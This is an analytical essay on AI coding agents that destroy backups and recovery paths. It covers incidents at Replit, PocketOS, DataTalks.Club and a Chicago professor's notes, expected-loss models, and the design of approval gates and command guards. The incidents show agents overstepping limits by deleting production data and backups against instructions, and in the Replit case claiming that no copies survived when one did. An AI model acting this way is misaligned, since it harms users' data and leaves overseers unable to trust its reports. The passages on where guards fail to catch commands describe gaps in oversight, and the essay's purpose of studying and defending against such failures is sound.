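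Restoring the records didn't undo all the harm. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin estimated the loss at around 100 hours of work, though he described the project as a demo app with real data. Heise adds that Replit was then using one database for previews, testing and production. An agent working on the development version could therefore reach the live records. The shared database may also explain why a rollback meant for the development environment restored them.

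Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones. This keeps a development agent away from live data, but the production database still needs its own backups. Replit's *September 4, 2026* (2026) update added scheduled backups for production databases, with one full restore point a day. Customers have to turn them on by choosing a retention period.

### William Baude's lecture notes

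On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes. Tom's Hardware reported the deletion two days later in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. According to the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva, in *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*, Baude came back from lunch to find a message in which Claude admitted the mistake. He recovered all the files through Dropbox, an online storage service.

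Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the rescue to Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach. Syncing alone wouldn't have saved the notes, because a sync service copies deletions as well as edits. An agent that can only change files on a laptop can't erase the history on Dropbox's servers, but one controlling a browser logged in to Dropbox might be able to.

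Cross also describes an incident from September 2026 in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to work only on a test copy. The cause was a Windows directory junction, a folder that points to another folder, so a test copy containing one can lead back to the original files. Whether or not the files were recovered, the user had only one set of files in some places where they thought they had two.

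### Where the surviving copy was

| Case | What the agent deleted | Did the same action remove copies? | Who held the surviving copy | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database | No, though the agent claimed it had | Replit, through a rollback open to the user | About a day |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | A whole course platform, including its database | Yes, all the snapshots the owner could see | AWS, out of the owner's sight | 24 hours |
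| PocketOS, April 2026 | A volume with the production database | Yes, all recent backups the owner could see | Railway, out of the owner's sight | About two days |
| Baude, November 2026 | A syllabus and a year of notes | No | Dropbox, through a history open to the user | Within two days |

In all four cases a copy survived on a company's servers, and the agent either couldn't delete it or didn't try. Lemkin and Baude could use a restore function themselves. Crane and Grigorev had to persuade a company to look for a copy it had never promised to keep, and both spent part of the wait preparing for a permanent loss. If Railway and AWS had deleted everything they were asked to delete, PocketOS would have lost three months of records and DataTalks.Club most of its history.

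None of the four agents issued a separate command to delete a backup. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the agents deleted the live systems with "volume delete" and "destroy" commands, which also deleted the backups. A special tier that covered only commands aimed at backups would have missed both cases in which backups disappeared. To catch them, a gate would have had to detect that the volume contained its own backups, or that deleting the database would delete its snapshots.

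A loss can also be unrecoverable without an agent having destroyed the means of recovery. The education business on Railway's forum had no backup to delete, so a stricter rule against deleting backups wouldn't have helped. It needed someone to switch backups on. Crane's post lists several earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from a user who watched an agent delete a dissertation, but it doesn't record whether copies existed or whether anyone got the files back, so those cases can't be classified.

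### What press cases can't show

All four cases ended in recovery, but they are traceable largely because somebody recovered the data and explained how. In Hapuarachchi's collection, by contrast, full recoveries were rare. Neither set of cases shows how likely an ordinary user is to get deleted data back.

Press cases also can't show how often agents' deletions go wrong, because nobody has counted how many volumes, snapshots and databases agents deleted in 2026 during routine work that went well. A handful of disasters would imply a much lower failure rate alongside a million successful deletions than alongside a thousand.

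The losses that reach the news are also unusual. All four owners noticed quickly: Crane within minutes, Grigorev when his site stopped loading, Baude after lunch, and Lemkin at his next session. No retention period ran out in any of these cases. If an agent deletes an old snapshot in March and someone needs it in September, nobody may connect the two events, and if nobody ever needs it, the deletion won't be reported. Press reports would therefore miss nearly all cases in which an agent quietly deletes a backup while the live data is fine, which is the situation a special tier is mostly meant for. The absence of such a case among these four is weak evidence that they are rare.

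Much of the detail comes from the people involved, who have reasons to favor their own side. Crane was in a dispute with two suppliers, Railway was defending its product, and Grigorev's two accounts are the main source for nearly everything known about his case. But Crane later conceded, in remarks PC Gamer quotes, that PocketOS had made a mistake by keeping a production key on a company computer. Reporters also make errors. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, though a different company makes it, and dates the deletion a day late.

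Early reports can also stay on record after later ones correct them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss", which was accurate on the Saturday. Anyone who relies on that summary will classify the case as a permanent loss, although Railway's account describes a full recovery.

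Controlled tests avoid most of these problems because the tester knows how many times the agent ran and what it could have deleted. Railway runs some tests of this kind. When Crane first raised the alarm, Cooper replied that the company had "evals for this", and Abdelwahab describes a system that continuously tests Railway's own assistant against real-world cases. But it was Cursor that deleted the volume, through the API and with a token it had found, and a good score for Railway's assistant is little evidence of what an outside agent will do with that access. Abdelwahab also gives no failure rates.

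A test would also have to record whether the user could still recover the data. In an invented example, an agent runs a cleanup task 1,000 times and wrongly deletes live data in 20 runs, and in 5 of those the same command also removes the backup. A test that counted only destructive actions would report a rate of 2%, while the rate of losses the user couldn't reverse would be 0.5%. That second rate could change a great deal if the tester moved the backups to another account, even with the same model and the same commands. A test that checked only the live data would also miss runs in which the agent deleted the backup and left everything else working.

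## Why rank an action highly if it harms nothing when it runs?

When an agent deletes a backup and leaves the live data alone, nobody has lost anything yet. The case for treating the deletion as dangerous depends on what happens afterwards, and it has three premises:

1. Serious mistakes recur, whether an agent, an engineer or a faulty program makes them.
2. A working copy turns most of those mistakes into delays.
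3. Without the copy, every such mistake costs much more, until someone rebuilds the protection.

If all three hold, deleting the copy leaves its owner worse off immediately, much as cancelling fire insurance leaves a homeowner worse off even when the house isn't burning.

Good evidence shows that agents keep making destructive mistakes, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) notes that a simple request like "reset the branch" can lead a coding agent to run a dangerous command such as a force push. OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's own edits, and it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to leave those edits alone. Five months later, Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, collected reports of deletions by a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the software executive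 Matt Shumer said it had wiped nearly every file on a Mac during a cleanup task. According to Vaughan, every reported deletion happened in full-access mode, without the sandbox that normally limits what the agent can touch.

*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage servers, reports that reviewers flagged three destructive file operations in action logs from 515 trials. It warns against reading this as a rate because it has no complete record of which actions the reviewers cleared.

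The argument for ranking backup deletion highly would hold even if the agent were perfectly reliable, because deleting a backup also removes protection against engineers' errors and failed disks.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company has one database and one backup. All of these numbers are invented:

- There is a 1% chance each day of a serious mistake that damages the live data.
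- The next backup is 7 days away.
- A serious mistake costs $2,000,000 without a working copy and $20,000 with one.
- Any copy has a 5% chance of failing when someone tries to restore it.

An agent now deletes the backup. The expected loss this adds takes four steps to work out:

1. The chance of at least one serious mistake in the week is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.793%.
2. With the backup in place, a mistake would cost $20,000 in 95% of cases and $2,000,000 in the other 5%. The average is $19,000 + $100,000 = $119,000.
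3. Without the backup, a mistake costs $2,000,000. The deletion has raised the cost of a mistake by $1,881,000.
4. Multiplying this by the 6.793% chance gives about **$127,800**.

If the company had two independent copies, both would fail in only 0.25% of cases (5% of 5%), and a mistake would cost $24,950 on average. Deleting one copy would raise this to $119,000, an increase of $94,050. Multiplying that increase by 6.793% gives about **$6,400**.

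In general, if *p* is the daily chance of a mistake, *d* the number of days until the next backup, *f* the chance that a copy fails, *L* the loss without a copy, *r* the loss with one, and *n* the number of independent copies before the deletion, then deleting one copy adds:

$$\left[1-(1-p)^d\right]\, f^{\,n-1}\,(1-f)\,(L-r)$$

Each additional copy multiplies the cost of a deletion by the failure chance, *f*. If *f* is 5%, deleting the only copy is 20 times as bad as deleting one of two, regardless of what the data is worth or how often mistakes happen. Deleting one of three copies adds only about $320.

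The dollar amounts are much more sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one number and keeps the others.

| Change to the example | Deleting the only copy adds | Deleting one of two adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $127,800 | $6,400 |
| Daily chance of a mistake is 0.1% | $13,100 | $660 |
| Daily chance of a mistake is 10% | $981,300 | $49,100 |
| Next backup is one hour away | $790 | $40 |
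| No new backup for 90 days | $1,119,700 | $56,000 |
| Each copy has a 40% chance of failing | $80,700 | $32,300 |

The 90-day row matters because, unless a scheduled job makes a new backup, the exposure lasts until somebody happens to look.

Copies may also fail more than five percent of the time. Compare the Cloud's *93% of IT Leaders Say Immutable Backups Are Critical for Ransomware* describes a 2026 survey of 700 IT decision-makers in which only 39% of the organizations that had suffered a successful ransomware attack recovered at least three-quarters of their data. The survey came from Object First, which sells backup storage. Ransomware attackers target backups, so copies probably fail less often after an ordinary mistake. But if copies are as unreliable as in the last row, deleting a spare matters five times as much, while deleting the only copy matters somewhat less because it might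 not have worked anyway.

### A new backup doesn't replace an old one

The example covers only mistakes that happen after the deletion. A new backup protects against those as well as the old one did, so an agent that makes one within the hour removes nearly all the added risk.

The old backup may also be the only way to undo an earlier mistake. Suppose a script miscalculates every customer's balance on Monday and nobody notices until Thursday. On Tuesday an agent deletes Sunday's backup and immediately makes a new one, which contains the wrong balances. The company can restore the new backup, but doing so won't bring back the correct balances.

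Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that the live data already contains a serious error nobody has noticed, and that the old backup predates it. Deleting that backup adds 0.02 × $1,881,000, or about $37,600, to the expected loss. Making a new backup doesn't reduce this figure, so a gate that lets an agent delete an old backup as soon as a newer one exists protects only against future mistakes.

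### When copies share a credential

The calculation for two copies assumed that they fail independently. They don't if one credential can delete both. A single mistake can then remove the live data and every copy at once, as happened at PocketOS.

If one serious mistake in five destroys everything the shared credential can reach, the expected loss for the week is about $28,500 with both copies behind that credential, compared with $1,700 for two independent copies. The second copy then gives almost no protection against the worst mistakes, though a list of backups would still show two.

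Moving one copy behind a separate credential cuts the expected loss to about $3,000. Deleting that copy then adds about $30,700 to the expected loss, while deleting the one in the shared account adds about $5,100. A gate that only counts copies would treat the two deletions alike, even though the first adds six times as much.

### When the agent is already confused

The 1% daily chance is an average over good and bad days. An agent that deletes a backup nobody asked it to delete has probably misunderstood something, such as which environment it is working in, and the same misunderstanding may lead to other mistakes. If the daily chance rises to 10%, deleting the only copy adds nearly $1 million.

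Some experiments suggest that errors cluster. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on chores in a text-based simulated household. The model completed 40.1% of tasks when none of its steps had failed, but only 6.7% when failed steps made up at least 40% of the text it had to work from. To find out whether the failed steps caused this drop, the researchers inserted extra ones into otherwise identical runs. This lowered success by only 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length, so most of the gap probably has other causes, such as some tasks being harder.

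The raw gap may be the more useful number for a gate, which has to predict trouble but doesn't have to explain it. Larger models show a gap too. GPT-5.1 completed 80.5% of the household tasks in runs without errors and 33.3% in runs with at least one. But failing at a simulated chore is very different from destroying a database, and nobody seems to have measured how much more likely an agent is to do serious damage after deleting a backup.

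Relying on the agent to notice its own confusion would be unwise. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's earlier errors lead to further ones when they are in its context, and that prompting the model to check its own work does not fully fix this.

### Isn't destroying live data worse?

Deleting a live database that has no copy costs $2,000,000 for certain, about 16 times the $127,800 cost of deleting a database's only backup.

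With one backup, the comparison is much closer. Deleting the live data costs $119,000 on average, slightly less than deleting the backup. This result depends on the mistake rate of 1% a day. Below about 0.93%, deleting the live data costs more, and at 0.1% it costs nine times as much. With two independent copies, deleting the live data costs about four times as much as deleting one of the copies.

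The objection is right in most well-run systems, where serious mistakes are rare or there are several good copies. But actions in the top tier only have to meet a threshold, not be equally bad. If an expected loss of $119,000 is enough to require a person's approval, so is $127,800. The objection does show that deleting a backup isn't always worse than deleting live data.

### What ransomware victims report

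No survey measures how much it costs when agents delete backups. Ransomware is the nearest substitute, because attackers who encrypt a company's data usually try to destroy its backups too. Sophos' *The Impact Of Compromised Backups On Ransomware Outcomes* (2024) presents a survey of 2,974 IT and security professionals whose organizations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Attackers tried to compromise the backups in 94% of cases, and 57% of those attempts succeeded.

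| Outcome | Backups compromised | Backups not compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Median recovery cost | $3,000,000 | $375,000 |
| Full recovery within a week | 26% | 46% |
| Paid the ransom | 67% | 36% |
| Attackers encrypted data | 85% | 52% |

The eightfold difference in cost almost certainly overstates the effect of losing backups. Nearly half of the organizations with intact backups had no data encrypted, so many of them were recovering from a smaller incident. As Sophos acknowledges, weak backup protection may be a sign of weak defenses elsewhere, which would make rebuilding more expensive regardless of the backups. Sophos sells services that detect attacks on backups, so it has a commercial interest in a large number. Its charts also differ from its text on two figures, showing 89% instead of 85% for encryption and $2.3 million instead of $2 million for the median ransom paid.

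Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 victims and reports a median recovery cost of $375,000 and a mean of $1.7 million, but doesn't break down the cost by what happened to the backups. Of the 1,214 organizations whose data attackers had encrypted, 66% used backups to get data back, which supports the premise that copies help.

Academic researchers with no product to sell have found a large effect on a different outcome, whether victims pay the ransom. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues analyzed 382 attacks from the records of the Dutch police and an incident-response company. They recorded whether each victim had backups and whether those backups allowed no recovery, a partial one or a full one, and found that backups played a pivotal role in the decision to pay. According to *Ransomware* (2025), the University of Twente's announcement of Meurs's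 doctoral thesis, organizations with recoverable backups were 27 times less likely to pay. If this is a ratio of odds, which regressions on yes-or-no decisions usually produce, the difference in probability is smaller, though still large.

These figures help estimate how much more a disaster costs without a backup, but not how likely a disaster is after an agent deletes one. An agent, unlike an attacker, usually isn't planning a disaster. The example's hundredfold gap between $20,000 and $2,000,000 is much wider than Sophos's eightfold gap, but using the narrower gap changes the result less than one might expect. If a mistake cost $250,000 with a working copy instead of $20,000, deleting the only copy would still add about $112,900 to the expected cost.

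MITRE ATT&CK's entry for these actions, *Inhibit System Recovery* (T1490), lists more than fifty attack campaigns, groups and malicious programs that have used it. One of them, the Maze ransomware, tried to delete Windows shadow copies before and after encrypting files. Separating this entry from data destruction helps defenders because an attacker who deletes snapshots first gives them a warning while the live data is still intact. But ATT&CK doesn't rank techniques by severity, so T1490 is a reason to treat these actions as a distinct kind but isn't evidence that they belong in the top tier.

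### The value of keeping options open

Economists met a version of this problem in the 1970s while studying dams and wilderness. A government that delays a dam can still build it next year, but it can't get back a valley it has flooded. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) showed that if the decision-maker expects to learn more later, losing the chance to use that knowledge is an extra reason against the irreversible choice, even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

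Deleting an old backup has the same structure. Suppose storing it for another week costs $50, and a scheduled audit next week will reveal whether the live data contains a hidden error. With the 2% chance used earlier, spending $50 to wait avoids an expected loss of about $37,600. If the audit finds nothing, the agent can delete the backup then.

Henry also pointed out that someone who replaces an uncertain future with a single typical outcome will choose the irreversible option too often. An agent that needs to free disk space is likely to make this mistake, because in the typical outcome the live data is fine and the old backup is a waste of space.

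The argument for waiting to delete data depends on someone learning something useful in the meantime. If no one will ever check the data, and any error in it would be too old to matter by the time it came up, waiting gains little. Keeping a copy can also close off options, because a backup full of personal records can leak irreversibly.

### Would a general penalty for closing off options be enough?

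AI researchers have tried to express this concern as a formula that could apply to any action, without a list of dangerous commands. The best-known attempt is probably relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward whenever an action makes other situations harder to reach:

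$$d_{RR}(s_t; s_t') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s_t'; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

Here *s*ₜ is the state after the action, *s*ₜ′ is the state if the agent had done nothing, and *S* is the set of all possible states. *R*(*x*; *y*) measures how easily the agent could get from *x* to *y* if it did its best. In the simplest version, *R* is the chance of ever reaching *y*. The penalty is the average drop in reachability over all states, and gains don't offset losses.

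A six-state model of a database is enough to test this. The live data is either good or bad, and the backup is good, bad or missing. The agent can damage the live data, delete the backup, make a new backup from the live data, or restore the backup over the live data.

| Before the deletion | States reachable if the agent does nothing | States reachable after it deletes the backup | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
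| Live data good, backup good | 5 | The same 5 | 0 |
| Live data bad, backup good | 5 | 2 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

If an unnoticed error has already made the live data bad, the formula rightly assigns a large penalty to deleting the good backup, because afterwards no state with good data can be reached.

When the live data is good, the formula gives zero penalty for deleting the only backup, because the agent could always make another one. Adding the time needed to replace the backup, with a discount of 0.99 per step, raises the penalty only to about 0.003. Yet the expected loss in this same situation was $127,800 in the earlier example.

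The formula fails here because *R* assumes that the agent acts as well as possible. An agent that never errs would rebuild the backup before anything went wrong. Krakovna and colleagues' full method partly corrects this by simulating what happens if the agent then stays idle. If another program might corrupt the data in that time, the missing backup counts against the agent. But the agent's own future mistakes still don't count, because it does nothing in the simulation.

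Another weakness is that the formula weights all states equally, so a customer database and a scratch file get the same penalty if they have the same possible states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value more. That would help here, but not in the good-data case, where the penalty is zero under any weights. It would be better to calculate *R* from how the agent actually behaves, including its mistakes, which would bring the penalty close to an expected-loss calculation.

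No gate could run this formula on a real server. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds and say the exact version isn't practical for anything more complex.

### Doesn't an "irreversible" tier already cover this?

Some of these actions do cause harm when they run. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme classes each call by its worst effect and puts unrecoverable destruction in R4, the top class. A careful reviewer would put deleting the only backup in R4 without needing a special rule.

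Changes to settings are harder to classify. If an agent cuts a backup retention period from 35 days to 7, it can restore the setting a moment later, but not any backups that expired in between. A reviewer would have to consider what happens to the backups as well as whether the setting can be reversed.

A larger problem is that one deletion can change the correct tier of other actions. Waghmare and Sufi let an operator lower a file edit to R1 (restorable) if the system first saves the earlier version, and R1 actions run without approval. Suppose an agent makes forty such edits and then deletes the saved versions. The edits ran without approval because they could be undone, and now they are permanent. Labeling each call by its own effect wouldn't catch this unless the deletion's label accounted for every edit that relied on the saved versions.

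Waghmare and Sufi's software already does something similar for leaks. Once an agent has read data, the software raises to R4 any later call that could send data out, unless its destination is on an approved list. An equivalent rule for recovery could raise the tier of later edits once a backup is gone, but it would come too late for the forty edits already made, which a gate can protect only by stopping the backup's deletion.

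An operator could therefore manage without a separate tier if its definition of "irreversible" includes actions that make other actions irreversible. Adding a sentence to an existing tier's definition has nearly the same practical effect as creating a new tier.

### Which copies the argument covers

Almost any file can be somebody's backup. An email attachment may be the last surviving copy of a contract, and a folder named `old_site` may hold the only earlier version of a web page. An approval gate that put deleting any such file in the top tier would interrupt people constantly, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval requests lead to fatigue and superficial consent.

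The attachment is less of a problem than it seems. If it is the last copy of the contract, it is no longer a backup of anything. It is the data, and an ordinary rule against irreversible deletion applies to it. The special rule needs to cover only the copies, histories and delays that people or systems rely on for recovery, and the calculations narrow these down further:

- the last working copy of data that would be expensive to lose
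- the last copy behind a separate credential, even if others remain in the main account
- the only version from before an error that people might still discover
- anything that removes several copies at once, such as an encryption key, a retention setting or a command that deletes a whole set of snapshots

The argument for a high rank is weak when an agent deletes one of several independent copies of the same version, data that a script can regenerate in minutes, or a backup that someone has tested and found broken. Those deletions can follow the ordinary rules.

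A gate will often lack the information to distinguish a spare from the only copy, and even modest doubt should then count for a lot. In the example, if there is a 10% chance that a supposed spare is really the only copy, deleting it adds about $18,500 to the expected loss, nearly three times as much as deleting a known spare.

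## How can software recognize such a command before it runs?

A gate has to classify a tool call before it runs, often within a fraction of a second. This is unusually hard for actions that destroy the means of recovery, because the same command can delete one of thirty snapshots or the last one. Software can match the command's text, parse it, look up the name of the operation, check the current state of the system, or send the call to a second AI model. Many products combine several of these methods.

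### Rules on command text

The method that takes the least computation compares a command with a list of known patterns. Emanuel and Gordon's *destructive_command_guard 0.4.5* (dcg) is an open-source program that runs this check between a coding agent and the shell. It first skips commands that contain no keywords such as `git` or `rm`, which clears most commands in microseconds. It then compares the rest with a list of safe patterns and a list of destructive ones, and allows anything that matches neither. The default rules cover several Git actions that destroy the means of recovery: force pushes, deleting a branch without checking whether its commits exist elsewhere, and dropping stashes (work that a programmer has set aside).

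dcg also has rules for four backup tools: borg, restic, rclone and velero. The restic rules cover removing snapshots, pruning data and deleting keys. Users have to switch these rules on, however, so a fresh installation lets an agent delete restic snapshots unhindered. The later *destructive_command_guard 0.5.6* still has a folder of backup rules. On Windows, according to Martech Zone's *Artificial Intelligence* page, dcg now blocks the command that deletes shadow copies by default. *Ward*, a much smaller guard for OpenAI's Codex, denies force pushes and deletion of the `.git` folder but lists no rules for backup tools.

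Text rules are fast and predictable, and anyone can read them. But they miss commands that do the same thing with different wording, and commands to services nobody has written a pattern for. Version 0.4.5 of dcg lists no rules for Railway, so it would probably have let the PocketOS request through.

Text rules also can't measure how much a command will destroy. Both dcg and Ward block a plain `--force` push and allow `--force-with-lease`. That is good general advice, but a plain force push sometimes drops nothing, and a push with a lease can drop commits that the agent has already fetched. dcg's optional stricter rules block every force push, which catches the missed cases but causes more false alarms.

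### Parsing commands and scripts

A command that searches a manual for `git reset --hard` contains a dangerous command but doesn't run it. A short Python script can delete a folder without containing any shell command. To handle such cases, a parser breaks the call into programs, options, quoted text and embedded scripts, and works out which parts the computer will execute.

dcg does this in stages. It looks for signs of an embedded script, extracts the script, and parses it with a grammar for its language. If the script contains further shell commands, dcg runs each of them through the full set of rules. This catches more than matching the outer command would, and it raises fewer false alarms about text that nobody will execute.

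When a parser fails or runs out of time, the gate must either allow or block the command by default. dcg normally allows a command it can't analyze, after a quick search for the most dangerous patterns, and it allows anything that takes longer than 200 milliseconds. Emanuel and Gordon argue that blocking a legitimate command is more disruptive than missing a dangerous one. That may be true of most shell commands, but it seems wrong for backups, where a false alarm wastes a minute and a missed command can cause permanent loss. Users can set dcg to block scripts it fails to parse. According to *Destructive Command Defence in Depth*, a July 2026 comparison of such guards, another guard called cc-safety-net follows scripts up to ten levels deep and has a strict mode that blocks whatever it can't parse.

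Even a perfect parser has only the command's text, so if a variable holds the name of the snapshot to delete, the parser may not be able to tell which snapshot that is. dcg also checks only shell commands and allows every other tool call, so its rules don't apply when an agent deletes a snapshot through a Model Context Protocol tool.

### Lists of cloud operations

Every request to a cloud service includes the name of an operation, such as `volumeDelete` or `DeleteSnapshot`. The name is the same whether the agent sends the request from a shell, a script or a dedicated tool, so checking it against a list of operation names avoids much of the difficulty of recognizing commands that can be written in different ways.

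Google keeps a list of such commands for its own backup service. Google Cloud's *Impacto* describes a detector that searches audit logs for the deletion of a backup from a protected vault. Google Cloud also flags requests to delete a backup image, which it calls "expire image", and the deletion of a backup template, a configuration that several applications can share. Deleting a template may leave existing backups in place, but it can stop future ones. All these detectors rely on logs, so they find a request only after it has been made. To stop the action, a gate has to check for the same command names before it forwards the request, or the cloud account has to refuse the operation.

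Software often has to check a command's arguments as well as its name, because the arguments determine what the operation does. On Amazon RDS, `ModifyDBInstance` can make a server larger or set backup retention to 0. In S3, as described earlier, deleting by version ID can erase a version or restore a hidden file. A useful list of commands therefore needs rules about arguments, and somebody has to update it whenever a service adds an operation.

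### Why a "destructive" hint can't show whether a copy survives

Developers choose the names of their Model Context Protocol tools, so a list needs an entry for each tool. Waghmare and Sufi built such a list for *Can You Undo It?*, sorting 536 tools from 20 servers into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). They put 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4, and 88 in the three classes between.

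The software first classifies a command by the broadest action its tool can take. Rules about the command's arguments can then lower the class, but only for narrow forms that somebody has checked. A database command that begins with `SELECT`, for example, doesn't automatically count as read-only, because it may call a function that changes data. A tool that isn't on the list gets R4 unless it has hints from a trusted source.

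For 481 of the tools, Waghmare and Sufi could compare their labels with the makers' own hints. They translated the hints into classes as follows:

- A read-only tool becomes R0.
- Any other tool that interacts with the outside world becomes R4.
- A tool that stays inside a closed system becomes R3 if it is destructive and R1 if it isn't.

The two sets of labels differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints gave a higher class in 85 cases and a lower one in 33. A gate that relied on the hints and required approval from R2 upwards would have skipped approval for 20 tools that needed it according to the list, and required it for 41 that didn't.

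The list may be wrong too, so these figures aren't error rates for the hints. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the list with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the list's, and 67 were higher.

Even better labels wouldn't reliably show whether a copy will survive, because a hint is fixed for each tool, while the outcome depends on the particular call and what is in storage at that moment. The tool's maker publishes one hint for all customers and can't know how many copies each one keeps. A dishonest or careless maker can also publish a false hint, so under the protocol, client programs should not rely on hints from servers they don't trust.

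### What the Git recovery tests found

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six Git and database tools in 16 scenarios, each with two versions of the text, and tried to undo the tools' effects. Undoing an ordinary Git commit worked. But when a colleague had added another commit after the agent's, the same undo removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the newest blocked the undo and preserved the colleague's work.

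The database tests had a similar problem. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action deleted the whole table. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but the new row was lost.

These results support checking the current state instead of trusting a label such as "restorable". They are less informative about the actions at issue here, because no scenario involved a force push or a deleted backup. The Git comparison also left out the reflog and unreachable commits, so a command that erased only those would have appeared to change nothing.

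### Checking a force push

A state check looks at what a command would destroy if it ran at that moment. *oops-guard* (2026) is a simple example. Before a dangerous shell command runs, it reports how many files the command would destroy and whether there is uncommitted work, then asks the user whether to proceed.

A gate can do something similar for the force push described earlier, in which the agent's commit D would replace B and C on the server's `main` branch. In the commands below, C and D stand for the commits' full hashes.

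1. Fetch the server's current tip under a new private name, with `git fetch --refmap="" origin main:refs/guard/before`. The empty `--refmap` stops the fetch from updating the agent's own record of `main`, which could weaken a lease in the same way as an editor's background fetch.
2. Test whether D's history contains the old tip, with `git merge-base --is-ancestor refs/guard/before D`. If it does, the push only adds commits and drops nothing. Here the test fails.
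3. List the commits that the branch would lose, with `git rev-list refs/guard/before ^D`. The result is C and B. The gate then crosses off any commit that another branch or tag on the server contains, and the rest would become unreachable.
4. Save a reference to the old tip on the server, with `git push origin refs/guard/before:refs/heads/recovery/main-1`. B and C now have a branch of their own, so garbage collection won't erase them.
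5. Decide whether to allow the push. If the answer is yes, run it as `git push --force-with-lease=main:C origin D:main`. If a colleague adds a commit between the check and the push, the lease fails and the gate starts again.

Saving the reference makes the decision much easier. Anyone with write access can now restore the branch, so the gate only has to decide whether the user wanted `main` replaced. If the save fails, the gate should treat the push as one that may permanently destroy work. An administrator should also forbid the agent from deleting branches whose names begin with `recovery/`, since otherwise the agent could remove the protection in its next cleanup. (When the purpose of the push is to remove a leaked password, a saved branch defeats it.)

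The check compares commits and ignores flags, so it works however the agent wrote the force push. The gate needs the names of the branches the push would change. If there are several, `git push --dry-run --porcelain` lists them without changing anything, and the gate can repeat the check for each.

Rebasing causes false alarms. When an agent rebases its own branch, Git puts the same changes in commits with new hashes, so the check lists the old commits as lost. `git cherry D refs/guard/before` marks old commits whose changes have an exact match in the new history. It generally won't match several commits that the agent has combined into one, but saving a few unnecessary references does almost no harm.

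### Counting the copies of a snapshot

Before an agent deletes a snapshot, a gate needs to know how many independent copies would remain. It can work this out as follows:

1. Find every snapshot the request would delete, including any that match a pattern or belong to a group.
2. List all copies of the same data, wherever they are.
3. Cross off copies that are incomplete, unreadable, known to be broken or about to expire.
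4. Group the rest by the credential that could delete them.
5. Check which dates the remaining copies cover, in case someone later discovers an old error.

Suppose a database has five copies. Saturday's is in a separate backup account. The other four are Sunday's, Monday's, Tuesday's and a second copy of Tuesday's in another region. These four are all in the main account, and one encryption key protects them. The table shows what each of four requests would leave.

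| Request | Copies still listed | Usable copies | Separate accounts | Newest copy from before Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one of Tuesday's copies | 4 | 4 | 2 | Sunday |
| Delete Sunday's copy | 4 | 4 | 2 | Saturday |
| Delete Saturday's copy | 4 | 4 | 1 | Sunday |
| Delete the main account's key | 5 | 1 | 1 | Saturday |

A gate that merely counted the listed copies would rank deleting the key as the safest of the four.

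Backup tools can supply part of this information. Restic's *Removing backup snapshots* describes a command that lists every snapshot in a repository. Restic deletes backups in two steps. First `forget` removes snapshots, then `prune` removes the data that only those snapshots used. The check has to run before `forget`, because removed snapshots no longer appear in the list.

The hardest part is finding all the copies. A gate that uses the agent's credentials may lack access to the separate backup account, and will then overestimate the danger. It can also underestimate the danger by counting a copy that doesn't include the data the command would destroy. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system that returns an agent's workspace to an earlier state, doesn't save a `.git` folder at the top of the workspace, so a rewind restores the files but doesn't undo any rebase or reset the agent performed in Git.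 This applied to only 2 of the 82 tasks in its tests, but in both a gate would be wrong to count the rewind as a backup of the Git history.

Two agents can also accidentally delete every remaining copy despite the count. If two copies remain and each agent asks to delete a different one at the same time, both checks may find a spare and allow the deletion. The gate needs to handle such requests one at a time and recount before each.

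### Why "delete volume" requires knowledge of side effects

The deletion request at PocketOS named only a storage volume, so a gate would have needed a record that deleting a Railway volume also deletes the backups inside it. With that record, the gate could have expanded the request to "this volume and all its backups" and found that only one backup, three months old, would remain.

AWS keeps a volume's snapshots when the volume is deleted, but by default it removes an RDS database's automated backups when the database is deleted. Someone therefore has to record how deletion affects backups in each service.

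Some side effects depend on a single option. The command `docker compose down` shuts down a group of containers, and adding `-v` also removes the volumes that hold their data. Both dcg and Ward have a rule for that option. `terraform destroy` is harder to assess because its effects depend on the state file. At DataTalks.Club, a gate would have had to read Terraform's plan, find the production database in it, and check what happens to that database's snapshots.

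These records go out of date. Since Railway changed its API, customers have had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, so a record from April 2026 would now overstate how permanent the loss is. If a provider removed such a delay, an old record would make a permanent deletion look reversible, which is more dangerous. When a gate has no record, it is safer to assume that deleting a resource also deletes every backup stored inside it.

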